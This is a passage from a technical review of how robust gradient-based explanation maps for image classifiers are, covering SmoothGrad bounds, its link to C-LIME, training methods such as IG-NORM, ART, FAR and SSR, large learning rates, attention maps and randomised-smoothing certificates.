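The averaged gradient therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,L/\sigma$, or about $0.8L/\sigma$, so doubling the noise halves the bound. No smaller constant works for every function, because $|x|$ has $L = 1$ and its averaged slope, $2\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1$, has a derivative of exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ at zero. The proof uses only the length of the gradients, so it also covers averages of their absolute values.

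In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) state a smaller constant, $L/(2\sigma)$, which the example of $|x|$ contradicts. Their proof treats the integral of $|p_x - p_y|$ as the total variation distance between the two densities, but the integral is twice that distance. Correcting this gives $L/\sigma$, and their conclusion that more noise makes the explanation more stable still holds.

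The bound is of little use for attacks on images. It depends on the number of pixels only through the length of the attack, which can be greater in larger images. The attack of Ghorbani and colleagues may change each pixel value by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255. On a 227-by-227 colour image with values from 0 to 1, its length can reach 12.3. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the bound at that length is $98L$, but two vectors no longer than $L$ can never differ by more than $2L$. The bound falls below $2L$ only for changes shorter than 0.25, or about a sixth of a brightness step per pixel value.

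Averaging also leaves some curvature in place. The Hessian of $f_\sigma$ is the average of the Hessians of $f$ at the noisy copies. Curvature of opposite signs cancels in this average, and a kink spreads out, but constant curvature remains. For example, the function $x_1 + 50x_2^2$ has the gradient $(1, 100x_2)$, and averaging over noise of any width leaves this gradient unchanged. The averaged gradients at $(1, 0)$ and $(0.98, 0.02)$ are therefore $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$. The bound does not apply here because this gradient can be arbitrarily long.

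Experiments are therefore needed to show whether averaging protects the maps of real networks. Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad maps, like softplus maps, were substantially more robust to direct attack than unsmoothed ones. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found that this protection works mainly against additive attacks, which add a number to each pixel value. They could still manipulate smoothed explanations by combining additive changes with non-additive ones, such as small rotations, which move the content of the image across the pixels. Later work derived certificates for averaged explanations, but each covers only the kind of change for which it was proved.

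### The link to LIME

SmoothGrad needs the network's gradient, while LIME uses only its outputs. Agarwal and colleagues proved that SmoothGrad nevertheless agrees in expectation with C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME adds Gaussian noise to the input, records the score of each noisy copy and fits a linear function to the scores by least squares. Unlike ordinary LIME, it weights all samples equally and does not limit the number of non-zero coefficients.

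The proof differentiates the blurred function in a second way. Writing $t = x + \varepsilon$ gives $f_\sigma(x) = \int f(t)\,p(t-x)\,dt$, where $x$ appears only in the density. The derivative of that density with respect to $x$ is the density itself times $(t-x)/\sigma^2$, so

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

C-LIME chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise $\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon) - b - w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big]$. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

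$$\mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = b\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,w = \sigma^2 w$$

because the noise has mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 I$. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ shows that $w$ equals $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$. For the single ReLU at zero, both methods give 0.5.

With enough samples, C-LIME therefore has the same Lipschitz bound as SmoothGrad and also becomes more robust as the noise gets wider. The result does not cover ordinary LIME for images or text, which switches off whole patches or words and has no noise level to adjust.

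The two methods also need very different numbers of samples. Each noisy copy gives SmoothGrad a derivative for every pixel but gives C-LIME only a single score. For a 227-by-227 colour image, C-LIME needs at least 154,588 copies for the best linear fit to be unique. The sample sizes that Agarwal and colleagues derive reflect this difference, since C-LIME's contains the number of features as a factor, while SmoothGrad's contains only the logarithm of that number.

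Agarwal and colleagues tested the theory on small networks with 10 units per hidden layer and data sets with 2, 11 and 15 numerical features. With $\sigma = 1$, the two explanations were close after about 100 samples. To measure robustness, they drew 10 random neighbours of each input, a tenth as far away as the noisy copies, and recorded the largest change in the explanation. This change approached zero for both methods as the number of samples grew. SmoothGrad levelled off sooner, at around 200 samples, and at a lower value. Because the neighbours were random, the experiment did not test the worst case.

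### Choosing the noise level and the number of samples

As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the averaged map approaches the plain gradient map. Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% gave a good balance between a sharp map and keeping the image's structure, although the best level varied from image to image. If $f$ is a probability, the formula from the LIME proof also shows that the length of the blurred gradient is at most $0.4/\sigma$. A wide enough blur therefore makes every map stable in absolute terms by shrinking it towards zero, but the map may stop describing the model's prediction well before that point.

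Noise can also push pixels out of their valid range. Half of the noisy copies of a completely black pixel have negative brightness, which never occurs in the training data. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *AdaptGrad* that these samples add extra noise to the map, and that users usually set $\sigma$ by hand or by a rule of thumb that doesn't account for the problem. *AdaptGrad* reports that the proportion of this extra noise reached 12.6% in a simple experiment.

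The average approximates the gradient of $f_\sigma$ more closely with more samples. If no gradient is longer than $L$, the typical error is at most $L/\sqrt{n}$, or $0.14L$ for 50 samples, and halving the error takes four times as many samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their maps beyond 50 samples, but a map that looks stable can still vary between runs. For the single ReLU near zero, the average of 50 sampled slopes has a standard error of 0.07. The true averaged slopes at $x = -0.01$ and $x = 0.01$ differ by only 0.08, so two runs on the same input can differ by as much as the true slopes at the two inputs. Using the same noise for both inputs removes this random difference, but the average then rises in jumps of 0.02 as $x$ increases, instead of smoothly.

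Fifty samples require 50 forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one for the softplus copy. Combining SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients at 200 steps takes 10,000 passes. In *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) avoid most of this computation by calculating the expected derivatives layer by layer, smoothing only at the non-linear units. They report a speedup of more than a hundredfold.

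### Comparisons with other methods

Later evaluations used measurements instead of judging by eye. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared their method with five others on six ImageNet networks, the last three of which are vision transformers. They ran SmoothGrad with 10% noise and 50 samples. The table shows their results for Integrated Gradients and then for SmoothGrad.

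| Network | Max-Sensitivity (lower is better) | Relative instability (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 30 / 102 | 0.40 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| EfficientNet | 0.35 / 0.05 | 19 / 17 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.06 / 0.10 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.90 / 0.11 | 23 / 24 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.14 |
| ViT-Base | 0.47 / 0.05 | 21 / 12 | 0.54 / 0.37 | 0.05 / 0.12 |
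| EVA-02 | 0.66 / 0.04 | 134 / 17 | 0.56 / 0.39 | 0.05 / 0.10 |
| DeiT3 | 0.64 / 0.04 | 42 / 40 | 0.64 / 0.43 | 0.02 / 0.03 |

Max-Sensitivity is 5 to 17 times lower for SmoothGrad than for Integrated Gradients, but it measures the absolute change in a map, so a map with small values automatically scores well. Relative instability divides the percentage change in the map by the percentage change in the image. SmoothGrad does clearly better on this measure for two networks, about the same for three, and more than three times worse for ResNet101. Both columns use 50 random changes per image. Myana and colleagues also left out the plain gradient, so their figures do not separate the effect of averaging from the effect of using gradients instead of Integrated Gradients.

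The last two columns give opposite results for SmoothGrad. The insertion score measures how quickly the network becomes confident as pixels are added in order of attribution, and SmoothGrad had the lowest score of the six methods on every network. But its maps ranked second for overlap with the object in the image on five of the six networks. A map can therefore highlight the right object and still rank the pixels poorly by their effect on the prediction, which is a reason to distrust judgements made by eye.

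*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reached a similar verdict with a test called ROAR, which removes the highest-ranked pixels from the images, retrains the network and measures how much accuracy it loses. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that SmoothGrad did no better than a single gradient map, and sometimes worse, although the single maps themselves did no better than a random ranking. Two variants far outperformed the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the noisy gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance. For each pixel,

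$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = (\mathbb{E}[g])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

where $g$ is the noisy gradient. The square of the ordinary SmoothGrad score is the first term on the right, and VarGrad is the second. The success of VarGrad suggests that the fluctuations which SmoothGrad averages away carry information about which pixels matter.

Other results are more favourable. *The Generalizability of Explanations* (2023) trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input, on the maps of several methods. SmoothGrad raised the paper's main generalisability score by 0.30 to 0.48 for three gradient-based methods. This indicates that the smoothed maps follow more regular patterns, though these need not match what the model relies on. Ajalloeian and colleagues found that smoothed explanations were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others.

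Part of the visual benefit is available without noisy copies. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, blurred a single map so that neighbouring pixels shared their scores. They showed networks grids of four images from different classes and measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the correct image. For Integrated Gradients, blurring located the correct image much better than SmoothGrad on both VGG11 and ResNet18, even with SmoothGrad at its best noise level between 1% and 30%. However, they used only 15 samples for SmoothGrad, fewer than the usual 50. The 129-pixel blur was also wide enough to spread some credit into neighbouring images that could not have influenced the prediction.

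## Training image models to have robust explanations

Training for robust explanations changes the network instead of how the map is computed. It needs no surrogate, but the network may lose accuracy or come to rely on different features.

Most of these training methods share a min-max form. With $\theta$ as the network's weights and $\ell(x,y;\theta)$ as its loss on image $x$ with label $y$, they solve

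$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(A(x), A(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is an attribution attack, and $\lambda$ determines how heavily its success counts against the network. For each batch of images, training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the weights fixed and search for the nearby image whose attribution differs most from the original.
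2. Keep that image fixed and adjust the weights to reduce both the loss and the difference.

Like the attacks, both steps need second derivatives, which makes training slow.

Adversarial training is the older method on which this form builds. It searches for the nearby image with the highest loss and trains on that:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big]$$

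Adversarial training often makes attributions more robust, even though they don't appear in its objective. Wang and colleagues' explanation is that it shortens the gradient of the loss, because a step of length $r$ can raise the loss by $r$ times the gradient's length, to first order. Two gradients no longer than $L$ differ by at most $2L$, so the map can change less when $L$ is smaller. This limits the absolute change in the map but not the change in the pixels' relative scores.

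### Penalising the change in Integrated Gradients

In *Robust Attribution Regularization*, Chen and colleagues apply Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the original image $x$ as the baseline and the perturbed image $x'$ as the input. The result, $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$, divides the change in loss among the pixels. Their first objective, IG-NORM, penalises its size:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{x'} \|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\Big]$$

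Their second, IG-SUM-NORM, moves the classification loss inside the maximum:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'} \big\{\ell(x',y;\theta) + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1\big\}\Big]$$

Adversarial training is a weak version of IG-NORM. By completeness, the entries of $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ add up to $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$. If the plain sum replaces the norm and $\lambda = 1$, the objective becomes $\ell(x) + \max(\ell(x') - \ell(x))$, which is the highest loss near $x$. If one pixel contributes 5 and another −5, the sum is 0 but the norm is 10, so IG-NORM penalises a change that adversarial training does not. The two objectives coincide for a one-layer network, because the worst perturbation moves every pixel in the direction that raises the loss and no contributions cancel.

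The method assumes that these contributions track changes in the map a user sees, but the two can differ because that map normally starts from a black baseline and explains the class score. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$, moving from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives contributions of $(0,1)$ when $(1,0)$ is the baseline, because only $x_2$ changes. With a baseline of zeros, the same move changes the attribution from $(0,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$.

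The objective was also hard to optimise. When training on MNIST stopped, the loss was around 1, but the attribution norm was still between 10 and 20. Chen and colleagues found that training became very unstable in deeper networks and suspected that the second derivatives were the cause.

### Aligning the gradient with the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, started from the observation that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks resemble the image. Their method, ART, trains for this resemblance directly. If $g_y(x)$ is the gradient of the true class's score, the triangle inequality gives

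$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g_y(x+\delta) - g_y(x)\| \;\le\; 2\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|g_y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \varepsilon$$

If the gradient equalled the image at every nearby point, it could change only as much as the image does. ART measures the mismatch by the cosine distance $d(g,x) = 1 - \cos(g,x)$. It also uses the gradient $g_{j}$ of the highest-scoring wrong class $j$, which should resemble the image less:

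$$\ell_{\text{align}}(x,y) = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g_y(x),x) - d(g_{j}(x),x)\big)\Big)$$

For each image, ART finds the nearby $\tilde{x}$ with the largest $\ell_{\text{align}}$ and then minimises $\ell(\tilde{x},y) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{align}}(\tilde{x},y)$. It computes the gradients in $\ell_{\text{align}}$ with softplus in place of ReLU, as earlier attacks on ReLU networks did.

Alignment is sufficient for a robust gradient but not necessary, since a linear model's gradient never changes, even if it looks nothing like the image. ART also assumes that bright pixels matter and dark ones don't. As Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020) point out in *FAR*, a black pixel adds nothing to the alignment whatever its gradient is, and most MNIST pixels are black. Changing the brightness scale from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] also changes the target map, although it barely improved the results on MNIST.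 Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) add in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* that ART shifts attribution away from objects that are darker than their surroundings.

### A general objective and its two instances

FAR is the min-max form itself, for any attribution and any smooth measure of difference. It also allows a target map supplied by a person in place of $A(x)$. Ivankay and colleagues show that IG-NORM and ART's alignment term are special cases, and they propose two new instances. Both compare Integrated Gradients maps from a black baseline by their Pearson correlation $\rho$. This measure is differentiable, which top-$k$ overlap and Kendall correlation are not. The first instance, AAT, trains only for robust attributions:

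$$\min_\theta \sum_{x}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{1 - \rho\big(A(\tilde{x}),A(x)\big)}{2}\Big]$$

The second, AdvAAT, also trains for robust predictions:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x}\max_{\tilde{x}}\Big[\ell(\tilde{x},y;\theta) + \lambda\, \frac{1 - \rho\big(A(\tilde{x}),A(x)\big)}{2}\Big]$$

The table gives one main result for each method. Overlap is the share of top pixels that Integrated Gradients maps keep under an attribution attack. The last column gives accuracy under an attack on the prediction.

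| Data set | Training | Accuracy | Overlap | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Ordinary | 86.8% | 8% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 83.8% | 56% | 42% |
| | IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 66% | 47% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.3% | 40% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 87.3% | 69% | 44% |
| | ART | 89.8% | 93% | 38% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 89.1% | 8% | 0% |
| | Adversarial | 80.0% | 81% | 68% |
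| | AAT | 88.4% | 91% | 0.02% |
| | AdvAAT | 80.2% | 90% | 61% |

Adversarial training alone accounts for much of the gain in overlap on all three data sets. But on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Singh and colleagues found that it lowered the overlap from 60% to 40%, while ART left it at 61%.

On Restricted ImageNet, AAT kept nearly all of its accuracy and made the maps robust without making the predictions robust at all. A map can count as robust while the prediction collapses because Pearson correlation ignores scale. If every score in a map falls to a tenth of its value, the correlation stays at 1, but the class score, measured from the baseline, also falls to a tenth. The result is therefore consistent with an inequality that Singh and colleagues derive from completeness, under which a class score can't change by more than the total change in its attribution. On CIFAR-10, AAT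 lowered accuracy from 90% to 74%.

The published comparisons between these methods are less reliable than their gains over ordinary training. Singh and colleagues compared ART on a large network with Chen and colleagues' results on a smaller one. On Flower, the larger network raised the overlap for ordinary training from 8% to 38%. Adversarial training reached 81% on the larger network and ART reached 80%, while IG-SUM-NORM reached 66% on the smaller one.

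Sarkar and colleagues ran their method on both networks. It penalises changes in attribution more where the original attribution was large. It also pushes the map for the true class to concentrate on a few pixels and the map for the closest wrong class to spread evenly. The overlap on Flower was 70% on the smaller network and 96% on the larger one. On GTSRB with the larger network, the method scored 92.1% and ART scored 92.0%.

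A network's random starting weights also affect how robust its explanations are. Ivankay and colleagues trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of initialisation. Accuracy hardly varied, but the overlap of the gradient maps ranged from 0.09 to 0.27 after ordinary training, from 0.11 to 0.40 after adversarial training, and only from 0.30 to 0.39 after AAT.

The attack in the FAR experiments was also short, with seven steps from each of three starting points, whereas Ghorbani and colleagues used up to 300 steps. It relied on softplus for its second derivatives and failed at extreme values of $\beta$, which made a fragile network look robust. A longer search might still succeed where overlaps stayed high under this attack.

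### Penalising curvature

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang and colleagues avoid the inner search. They call an attribution $(\lambda,r)$-locally robust at $x$ if

$$\|A(x) - A(x')\| \le \lambda\,\|x - x'\| \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ within distance } r \text{ of } x$$

and globally robust if this holds for all inputs. Their first theorem states that the $\lambda$ of a gradient map is at most proportional to the Lipschitz constant $L$ of the model. The proof divides $2L$ by the distance to the worst neighbour, though, and that distance can be arbitrarily small. For $f(x) = |x|$, $L$ is 1, but at $x = t$ the slope changes by 2 just beyond zero, so $\lambda$ is about $2/t$ and grows without limit near the kink.

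Their second theorem shows that SmoothGrad's averaged gradient is globally robust with $\lambda \le 2F/\sigma^2$ if the score never exceeds $F$ in absolute value. Unlike the bound $0.8L/\sigma$, this one doesn't require a limit on the model's gradient.

For training, they penalise the largest eigenvalue $\xi_{\max}$ of the loss's Hessian, since to first order it limits how far the gradient can move:

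$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(x,y;\theta) + \beta s\,\xi_{\max}(x)\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and $s$ a scaling constant. They call the method Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR). For a ReLU network they use the formula

$$H \approx W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top$$

where $p$ lists the class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores. The matrix has a row for every pixel value, 3,072 for CIFAR-10, but its non-zero eigenvalues are those of a matrix with one row per class, so the calculation needs only a 10-by-10 matrix.

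A two-class example shows what this penalty measures. If the classes have probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ and gradients $w_1$ and $w_2$, the formula gives

$$\xi_{\max} = p(1-p)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability but about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so the penalty almost disappears once the network is confident. The other factor is the squared length of a gradient. The formula leaves out the gradient's jumps at ReLU kinks, which are the only places where the relative scores of the pixels can change, because within a linear region the gradient of a two-class loss can change only in length or sign. SSR is therefore closer to a penalty on gradient length than its name suggests.

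Wang and colleagues also propose Uniform Gradient, a variant of SmoothGrad that draws the noisy copies from a uniform distribution of radius $r$ around the image:

$$A(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim U(x,r)}\big[\nabla f(z)\big]$$

They compared both remedies on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20 networks, using 50 samples for each averaged map and attacks of 50 steps. The table gives the average cosine distance between the maps before and after an attack on the top pixels, for pixel changes of 2 to 16 brightness levels. Lower distances are better. The accuracies are for the training images.

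| Training | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient | Accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.22 | – | – |
| SSR | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

SSR made every kind of map more robust and took less time than adversarial training. On these small images, averaging helped much less than training. IG-NORM produced by far the most robust maps, but its network misclassified half of the training images even in the best of several attempts.

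Averaging mattered more on ImageNet, where Wang and colleagues used an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50. The distance was 0.31 for gradient maps, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for Uniform Gradient. But on Flower, SmoothGrad scored 0.09 and Uniform Gradient 0.17, so neither kind of noise is better in general. Attacks designed for the gradient map of an ImageNet network also disturbed its Integrated Gradients map, but had less effect on the two averaged maps.

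### Robustness from a large learning rate

In May 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues argued that ordinary training can produce robust gradient maps without any penalty if it uses a high enough learning rate $\eta$ (the size of each step through the space of weights). They call this effect implicit curvature regularisation.

A single weight $w$ with the loss $hw^2/2$ illustrates the first half of the argument. Each step of gradient descent replaces $w$ with $(1-\eta h)w$, which moves towards the minimum only if the curvature $h$ is below $2/\eta$. A learning rate of 0.005 tolerates a curvature of up to 400, but a rate of 0.5 tolerates only 4. Training with a large rate therefore cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum. Researchers call the region just below the rate at which training diverges the edge of stability. For stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of images at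 each step, an earlier result gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta) \le \frac{2}{\eta}$$

where the Gauss–Newton matrix $G_\theta$ approximates the Hessian with respect to the weights.

The second half connects the weights to the input. If the first layer computes $Wx$, changing the image by $\delta$ has the same effect as changing the weights by $W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$. It follows that

$$\|\nabla_x f\| \le \frac{\|W\|}{\|x\|}\,\|\nabla_W f\|$$

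so a network that barely reacts to changes in its weights can't react strongly to changes in the image. Later layers give similar inequalities. With $h_{l-1}$ as the input to layer $l$ and $\theta_l$ as its weights, they combine into

$$\lambda_{\max}(G_x) \le \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)}{c(x)} \le \frac{2}{\eta\,c(x)}, \qquad c(x) = \sum_{l} \frac{\|h_{l-1}\|^2}{\|\theta_l\|^2\,\|\nabla_x h_{l-1}\|^2}$$

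where $G_x$ approximates the Hessian with respect to the image. Mehrpanah and colleagues conclude in their Proposition 1 that, of two networks trained at rates $\eta_1 < \eta_2$, the second has an expected largest input curvature that is no greater, up to approximation.

The proposition assumes that training is close to convergence and stable, that the loss is twice differentiable in the weights and the input, and that $c(x)$ does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked the third assumption only on a three-layer network for MNIST. They also assume a constant learning rate, but let it decay in their experiments.

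Even under these assumptions, the proof shows only that the upper bound on the curvature falls. With $c(x)=1$, the bounds for the two learning rates above are 400 and 4, but the actual curvature could rise from 2 to 3. The proof cites evidence that the gap between curvature and bound shrinks as the rate increases, but the gap shrinks in this example too. For cross-entropy loss, $G_x$ is also the matrix that SSR penalises, so the theory is more informative about the gradient's length than about its direction.

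The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They scaled each gradient map to length 1 and searched for the nearby image that changed it most. If the map turns by an angle $\alpha$, its sensitivity is $2\sin(\alpha/2)$, apart from a very small term that discourages changes in the prediction. A sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of 36°, and 0.10 to 6°. The table shows averages over 500 images and, for ResNet50, also includes the sensitivity to random changes.

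| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | Sensitivity, attack | Sensitivity, random | ViT accuracy | Sensitivity, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation inserted afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 68% | 0.08 |
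| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 73% | 0.07 |

The smooth activation is softplus for ResNet50 and GELU for the transformer. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the model against small changes to its weights that raise the loss. The gradient penalty adds the length of the input gradient to the loss. Mehrpanah and colleagues call it explicit curvature regularisation, but it doesn't contain the Hessian. The penalty matched the large learning rate on ResNet50 but took about four times as much compute to train. They did not test IG-NORM, ART, FAR or SSR.

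Using one large rate for the whole transformer made training unstable. They traced the problem to the final classification layer, so they gave it a rate of 0.01 and the rest of the network 0.1. The improvement was small because the baseline was already 0.11.

The drop from 0.61 to 0.10 probably overstates the benefit. The ResNet50 baseline used a learning rate of 0.005, which Mehrpanah and colleagues chose partly because several alternatives diverge at higher rates. The large rate, 0.5, also raised accuracy by six points, so someone tuning the learning rate for accuracy alone would probably have chosen the more robust network anyway.

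The attack, which took ten small steps, was also weak. On the network with the large learning rate, random changes turned the gradient map more (0.15) than the attack did (0.10). The worst change in a set can't have less effect than the average one, so either the attack missed worse changes or the random changes were larger. Similarly, the 0.00 for inserted softplus doesn't show perfect robustness, since random changes gave 0.13. Under random changes, the large learning rate lowered the baseline's sensitivity only from 0.23 to 0.15.

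Results on smaller images were mixed. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the large rate lowered the sensitivity of the gradient from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18 and using softplus from the start lowered it to 0.08. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57. For Integrated Gradients on the same network, the large rate raised the sensitivity of the maps slightly, from 0.11 to 0.14.

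### Why attention maps behave differently

Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that these gains often don't carry over to attention weights. The softmax in an attention layer makes the weights positive numbers that add up to 1. Their entropy, $-\sum_i A_i \log A_i$, is highest when all tokens get equal weight and zero when one token gets everything.

Suppose the entropy of an attention layer's weights cannot fall below some minimum. The higher this minimum, the closer the attention weights must stay to uniform, and the less an attacker can change them. With two tokens and no minimum, an attack could move the weights from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, a distance of 1.41. If the entropy must stay above 0.65, just below the maximum of 0.69, both weights stay between about 0.35 and 0.65 and can move only 0.42. A large learning rate makes gradients more stable, but it also increases the weight matrices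 that produce the attention scores. This lowers the minimum entropy, so an attack can change the attention weights more.

Proposition 2 states that sensitivity falls as the minimum entropy rises. But the proof covers only the largest distance between any two allowed attention patterns, which is again an upper bound. A small change to the image may shift a layer's attention much less than that.

Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with kernelised attention to test the role of normalisation. Kernelised attention applies a function $\phi$ to the query and key vectors and uses $\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)$ as the weight, without dividing by the sum of the weights. The table gives the sensitivity of five kinds of attention map on Imagenette, with GELU as $\phi$. Rollout and flow trace attention through the layers back to the input.

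| Attention map | Softmax, baseline | Softmax, large rate | Kernelised, baseline | Kernelised, large rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Mean over layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Attention combined with gradient | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 1.01 |

With softmax, the large learning rate improved none of the maps and made rollout almost three times as sensitive. The baseline maps, however, were stable mainly because the network attended to all parts of the image almost equally. Their average entropy was 5.26, against a maximum of 5.27. The large rate lowered the entropy to 5.03, and the maps became less robust as the network began to attend to some parts of the image more than others.

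Kernelised attention restored the benefit for three of the five maps, but the combination with the gradient got worse. The benefit also depended on GELU. With ReLU, softplus and two other functions, more concentrated attention was again more sensitive, even though GELU and softplus have similar shapes. Normalisation therefore can't be the only cause, and it doesn't always block the gains. On CIFAR-10 with ordinary softmax attention, the large rate lowered the sensitivity of the averaged map from 0.59 to 0.34, but raised that of rollout from 0.70 to 0.77.

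All of these networks were small or trained from scratch on small data sets, and the benefits were least reliable where data was scarce. On STL10, which has few labelled images, the large learning rate raised the sensitivity of kernelised rollout from 0.12 to 0.61. Replacing softmax makes existing pretrained weights unusable. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test pretrained transformers, and they warn that the link between learning rate and input curvature may not hold for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. Their entropy argument assumes a fixed number of tokens.

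## Guarantees on how far an explanation can move

A failed attack shows only that one search found no harmful change. This was a problem for years in research on robust predictions, where stronger attacks broke many defences that had withstood the attacks known at the time (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

A certificate is a proved bound that holds for every change of a stated size and kind, including changes that nobody has tested. The attribution certificates in this section adapt randomised smoothing, which researchers first developed to certify class labels.

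### Randomised smoothing for class labels

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, classifies many such copies of the image and predicts the most frequent class. Suppose the top class comes up with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed prediction stays the same for every change whose Euclidean length is below

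$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

$\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability $p$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.8$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \cdot (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53$.

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, where it uses only the probability $p_A$ that a noisy copy lands in class A. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. The probability of class A falls the most if the boundary of the class is flat and perpendicular to $\delta$, because the cloud then moves straight towards it. It then falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The argument assumes nothing about the network, so it works for networks of any size. No larger radius would be valid for every classifier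 with the same probabilities.

For a real network, $p_A$ has to come from sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies to guess the top class.
2. Classify 100,000 more and calculate a lower confidence limit for $p_A$.
3. If the limit exceeds one half, return the class and the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Otherwise, abstain.

With the settings Cohen and colleagues used, the chance of returning a wrong certificate is at most 0.1%. Even if all copies receive the same label, the certified radius is at most $1.5\sigma$ with 100 copies and $3.8\sigma$ with 100,000. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

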